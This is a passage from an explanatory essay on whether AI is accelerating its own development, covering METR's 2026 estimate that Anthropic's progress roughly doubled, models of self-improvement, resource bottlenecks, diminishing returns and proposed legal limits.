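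Tadepalli calculates a return like λ/β for each kind of improvement, and both returns have to be above 1 for software progress to keep accelerating on a fixed stock of computers. Recent trends give a central estimate of 3.45 for capability, with a 95% range of 0.60 to 8.22, but only 1.07 for efficiency, with a range of 0.45 to 2.52. When Tadepalli drew random values for the uncertain inputs, both returns were above 1 in 49% of the draws, and efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80%.

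The result depends most on the speed of efficiency progress. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Published estimates of that speed differ by a factor of about ten, so better measurements could raise or lower the 49% figure a lot.

The model counts only the computing power used to run AI researchers. It leaves out the computing power they need for experiments and for training new models, and Eth and Davidson thought both needs could slow an explosion. The model also has no minimum generation time and no maximum ability, so in the 49% of draws where progress keeps accelerating, AI's ability becomes infinite in a finite time. Ord's theorem would rule that out if there were any minimum generation time, but with the same returns, AI could still improve until it reached whatever limit it met.

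## What measurements of AI progress show so far

AI companies hold most of the data needed to model AI self-improvement, such as how quickly unreleased systems are getting better and how much research those systems already do. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, Anthropic let staff of METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, examine some of this data in its internal records. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

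### How METR measured the pace

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's estimate took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. METR held about 15 interviews and saw test scores for unreleased models, training records, staff numbers and figures on how much Anthropic used its own AI. It took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that METR neither asked for nor got a chance to try the unreleased models itself.

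The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. No single test suits both weak and strong models, so Epoch AI's index combines many. It gives each model an ability, C, and each test a difficulty, D, and looks for the values that best fit the equation

expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. As with Elo ratings, each extra point multiplies the odds of success on a given test by a fixed amount.

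Earlier in 2026, Anthropic estimated that its older models' scores had risen by about 13.6 points a year. METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, which would be about 26 points a year. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that a five-point gain corresponds to a doubling in the length of the coding tasks a model can do. If that holds for Anthropic's version of the index, the doubling time fell from about 4.4 months to 2.3 months.

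The table shows how much the estimate depends on the method.

| Measure | Pace compared with before |
| --- | --- |
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the same scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis that includes models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 come from different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and most of them fit the data about equally well. This is probably because strong models get nearly everything right on the easier tests. Their place on the scale then depends on a few hard tests, and the data provide little evidence of how much harder those are than the rest.

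METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or Anthropic may do less than other developers to tune its models to tests.

Someone who saw only Anthropic's released models could reasonably have concluded that there was one jump and no lasting change. Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the old trend, about five months' worth of progress, but Claude Opus 4.7, which came out later, was only about one point above it. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR also had scores for three unreleased models whose training ended between July and October 2026. METR placed each on the timeline at the date when most Anthropic staff could use it. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues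 that these models rule out the single jump. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement.)

Progress also sped up across the industry, at least partly because of reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. Epoch AI looked at four measures from 2023 onward and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. The best fit for each of those three was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. People invented reasoning models, so acceleration alone doesn't show that AI is improving itself.

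### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration at Anthropic. If Anthropic's research pace has doubled, it would have reached only 1.2 times its old pace without AI. AI's help would therefore make research about 1.7 times as fast.

METR calls this judgement very uncertain. It thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, and Anthropic's staff disagree about AI's share. One researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

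METR is confident that training compute didn't grow faster than before. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, whose author works at OpenAI, describes sceptics who noticed that Anthropic's spending on computing seems to be growing even faster than its models' abilities. Both could be true, because a company also needs computers for experiments and for running AI assistants, so its total computing could grow faster while training compute stayed on trend. Some of the progress credited to AI's help would then be due to increased spending on computing.

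In informal emoji polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. A few months earlier, they had given about half that figure for Claude Mythos 5. METR treats the polls as very loose evidence, but even if the figure of 12 were accurate, the pace of AI development could have only doubled. If 55% of the work of building a model went 12 times as fast and the rest took as long as before, the whole would take about half the time.

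The amount of code is a less subjective measure. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated from this figure that AI coding assistants at least doubled a researcher's output under every model he tried. For example, if output rises with the cube root of the amount of code, eight times the code doubles output. But his calculation assumes that a line of the new code is as useful as a line of the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

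In a survey of people who use AI at work, METR (2026) distinguished between how much faster people do tasks and how much more value they produce. The two differ because when AI makes some tasks quicker, people do more of them, including many they wouldn't have bothered with before. Someone who writes a program in ten minutes instead of two hours has sped up that task twelvefold, but has gained much less than two hours' worth of value if the program was hardly worth writing.

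### What Anthropic kept back

METR's full report ran to about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The missing parts include estimates of progress in algorithms, details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts for future models.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He defended them on the grounds that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. This worry is reasonable if the details would work at other companies, but secrecy would also hide a weak case. METR's independent access makes a weak case less likely. Still, METR depends on companies for future access, and it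 disclosed that one team member had discussed a role with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

METR could also compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In August the company reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, though not yet by a factor of two. In the private version of the report, it gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

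Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for progress that AI has dramatically accelerated. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. A few days before METR published the review, Anthropic disclosed in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it might "imminently meet" the threshold, as Hyperdimensional notes. In a further amendment on November 10, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current ones.

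### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

A doubled pace is far short of an intelligence explosion. The futurist Ramez Naam argued in a September 2026 guest post on the blog Noahpinion that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. In Burtsev's model, the loop sustains itself only if R, the size of the next gain as a fraction of the one that produced it, reaches 1. If Naam's measure of the loop is comparable, R is now between 0.1 and 0.2. Each gain would then lead to further gains of R + R² + R³ and so on, totaling only 11 to 25% of the original.

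METR's figures allow a rough comparison. If people and money keep producing new gains at a constant rate and R stays the same, the loop multiplies the pace by 1/(1 − R). The table uses METR's guess that 80% of the acceleration is due to AI.

| Total acceleration | Speed-up from AI alone | R |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.3 times | 1.2 times | 0.18 |
| 2 times | 1.7 times | 0.40 |
| 3 times | 2.1 times | 0.53 |

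The lowest row matches Naam's estimate. In the middle row, the loop is two to four times as strong as he thinks, but it would still have to be two and a half times stronger to sustain itself. Even in the highest row, R is well below 1. So Anthropic's progress could have doubled, mostly because of AI, without being close to runaway.

This is less reassuring than it looks, because R can change. It should rise as AI takes over more of the research and fall if ideas get harder to find. METR's data cover too short a time to show which effect is stronger, and gains from the newest models may not have shown up in the next ones yet.

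Naam also doubts that AI can do research without help. OpenAI recorded how often its models finished internal research tasks without human intervention and grouped the tasks by how long a person would need. On tasks of less than 15 minutes, the models succeeded only 86% of the time, though tests and forecasts had suggested that they could handle much longer tasks.

| Source | Length of task at 80% success |
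| --- | --- |
| OpenAI's internal research tasks, January to July 2026 | About 15 minutes |
| METR's coding tasks, Claude Mythos Preview | 3 hours |
| Estimate from the index for GPT-5.6 Sol | About 4 hours |
| Estimate from the index for GPT-6 Astra | About 11 hours |
| Forecast for July 2026 in *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress | About 11 hours |

A five-hour project contains twenty 15-minute steps. If a model has an 86% chance of completing each step and can't recover from a failure, it finishes the project only about 5% of the time (0.86^20). At 99% per step, it would finish 82% of the time. Real models can notice some of their mistakes and try again, so this calculation is too pessimistic, but it shows why small gains in reliability could matter so much.

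The rows of the table measure different things, as Naam acknowledges. METR's coding tasks are self-contained, while a task inside OpenAI may depend on conversations, old code and unwritten knowledge. OpenAI also counted only successes without human help. A researcher who has to correct a model once in an hour might still save most of the hour. That saving would appear in METR's estimate of the pace but not in OpenAI's measure of independent work.

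Much of the disagreement therefore comes from measuring different things. METR asked how fast people and AI improve models together, and Naam asked whether AI could keep the process going alone. They agree that AI can't yet keep it going alone. METR found that AI working on its own doesn't make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, though researchers described "signs of life". Naam cites an Anthropic chart in which AI collaborates on or leads more than 90% of research tasks but completes none autonomously.

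They differ more about what comes next. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation of Anthropic's data in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and does nearly all of it by the end of that year. He concludes from a naive extrapolation that full self-improvement may be less than a year away. But a trend in how often AI leads a task is poor evidence about when it will need no help, since there are no cases yet of AI working without help. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) combined the two views earlier in the year in *Lossy self-improvement*. He expected AI tools to bring at least a year of rapid progress and argued that self-improvement is real but doesn't lead to a fast takeoff.

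Running more copies of a model is one way to get more research from it. Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that extra copies help a lot with speed but much less with problems that are too hard for one copy. Probability can explain this difference. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, 100 independent attempts give a 63% chance that at least one succeeds. If its chance is one in a million, 100 attempts give only a 0.01% chance. More attempts don't help at all if the model always makes the same mistake.

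Copies can also divide up the work and build on each other's results, which the calculation leaves out. OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, is often credited to a large group of agents. Naam's argument is about how much such groups usually gain, and he admits that there is less experimental data than he'd like.

### Data, money, chips and energy

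METR saw no sign that a shortage of data, computing power or ideas would prevent further progress at Anthropic in the next 12 months. It isn't confident in this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more. External constraints could matter much more over several years.

In 2024, Epoch AI estimated the largest training run that each of four constraints would allow by 2030. The last column compares its central estimates with the largest runs of 2026, which used about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP.

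| Constraint | Largest run in 2030 (FLOP) | Compared with 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Electric power | 2 × 10^29 | 150 times |
| Chip production | 9 × 10^29 | 700 times |
| Training data | 2 × 10^30 | 1,500 times |
| Delays between steps of the calculation | 3 × 10^31 | 23,000 times |

Power is the tightest constraint. Genewein and colleagues' growth factors for hardware and investment multiply to 3.75 a year, so if the whole increase went into the largest training runs, their compute would grow about 200-fold in four years. The available power would allow 150-fold growth. On these figures, power would start to slow the trend around 2030 but wouldn't stop it, and developers could make up for some of the loss with better algorithms or more efficient chips.

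The estimate for data includes images, video and other material, so it is higher than warnings about AI running out of text would suggest. For text alone, Epoch AI estimated the usable public stock in 2024 at about 300 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and expected developers to use it all between 2026 and 2032. Naam points out a way around this in fields such as mathematics and parts of programming, where machines can generate endless problems and check the answers themselves. This would help much less in subjects where answers are hard to check, so progress could become more uneven.

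The money available to AI companies has been growing faster than these trends require. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a rate of 8-fold a year in early 2026. In November, the Associated Press reported in "Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever" that Anthropic's stock market listing that month had raised about $81 billion.

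Todd explains that most of the apparent acceleration in the revenue figures comes from adding together two companies with different growth rates. OpenAI's revenue was growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. Suppose one company starts with revenue of 10 and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another starts with 1 and grows tenfold. Their total grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, although each company's growth rate stays the same.

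Tenfold annual growth can't last long. If a company's annual revenue started at $50 billion and grew at that rate, it would exceed the output of the present world economy in less than four years. Investors can pay for computers before the revenue arrives, but only while they expect it to come.

### Research that gets harder

Each additional dollar and AI researcher may also contribute less to progress over time. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues made the best-known measurement of this effect in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the source of the eighteenfold fall in research productivity that Thorstad cites for chips. They divided a technology's growth rate by the research effort behind it, measured as spending divided by the wages of skilled workers. Transistor density grew at a steady rate of about 35% a year from 1971 to 2014, so the whole fall came from a rise in research effort.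 Each researcher contributed about half as much to the growth rate as one had ten years before.

But in the same data, chips kept improving at a steady rate for four decades because companies increased their research fast enough, by about 7% a year. If AI can increase the amount of research much faster than that, progress needn't slow even as new ideas get harder to find.

AI software may need a far larger increase in research, however, because it improves so quickly. At the threefold yearly gain that Genewein and colleagues use, efficiency doubles about 1.6 times a year. If each doubling took 14% more research than the last, as with chips, research would have to grow by 23% a year to sustain that pace. If β in the growth equation is 0.6, each doubling takes 52% more, and research would have to nearly double every year. If AI's help doubled research once, that would sustain the pace for about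 three years in the first case and one year in the second. Nobody has measured β for AI well enough to tell which case is closer to the truth.

METR similarly thought a clear acceleration would be surprising. Unless a company grows its training compute faster, diminishing returns mean it has to increase its other inputs a great deal to speed up progress much. METR's result suggests that AI's help did increase those inputs, and METR saw no strongly diminishing returns. But a year of fast progress doesn't show how quickly ideas will run out later.

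### Checking work that people can't do

AI models become harder to measure as they improve. Understanding AI explains that METR needs some tasks a model can solve and some it can't. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in METR's collection, so METR couldn't set a clear upper limit on its ability. The same thing happened to FrontierMath's hardest tier. Models are also nearing the maximum scores on Anthropic's own tests, so if scores rise more slowly in the future, the cause could be the tests rather than the models.

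This also affects training, because a model learns most easily when someone can tell it whether its answer was right, and people struggle to do that for work beyond their own ability. In mathematics, the program Lean partly solves this problem because it can check even a proof that no person could have found. Similarly, AI developers can train two models and see which one scores higher. But a good result in a small experiment may not carry over to a full training run, and a test score can't show whether the researchers asked a worthwhile question. People will probably remain useful longest for making those judgements.

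### Experiments that take as long as they take

Some delays in research don't depend on how intelligent the researcher is. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that intelligence isn't "magic fairy dust". Cells take time to divide, drug trials have to wait to see whether patients recover, and thinking can't replace data that a particle accelerator hasn't produced yet. He still expected AI to fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10, partly because better experiments can produce more information in the same time.

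AI research has fewer such waits than biology because most of its experiments run on computers. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because an idea took a day or two to program, and that with AI's help they now try many more. But Brinsa notes that researchers who prepare experiments faster still have to wait for training runs, and that a batch of fast experiments may turn up nothing useful. As AI shortens the programming, waiting for computers takes up a larger share of the time.

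Anthropic finished training one unreleased model in July, another in August or September, and a third in September or October. These dates are a hint about the length of a full cycle, but the month or two between models isn't the generation time in Ord's sense, because a company can prepare several models at once. Nobody has published how long it takes for an improvement in one model to help produce the next.

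### Deliberate limits

Companies and governments can also choose to slow down. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that on September 12 Amodei called on the industry to improve its models' abilities more slowly. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump disagreed. By METR's estimate, Anthropic was still moving at about twice its old pace in October. Supporting a general call to slow down is easier than following it, because a company that slows down alone risks losing its lead.

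Safety tests have kept at least one model from the public. In "OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports" (September 2026), Reuters reported that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Shelving a release doesn't necessarily stop a company from using the model in its own research or from training a better one.

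A law could go further. "The strongest AI bills yet", a December 2026 article in the AI policy publication Transformer, compares the main proposals in the US Congress. Three would let the government block dangerous models. One of these, the SAFE AI Act, would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. As of December 4, it was a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would outlaw superintelligent AI.

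Neither is law. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, which makes strong legislation more likely, but it would still need President Trump's signature. A ceiling in American law also wouldn't bind developers in other countries.

A limit on the speed of progress would need a way to measure speed that companies and regulators both accept. METR had more access to a leading company's data than any outsider before it, but its analyses of the same test scores gave estimates ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, so a company accused of going too fast could choose the analysis that gave 1.1.
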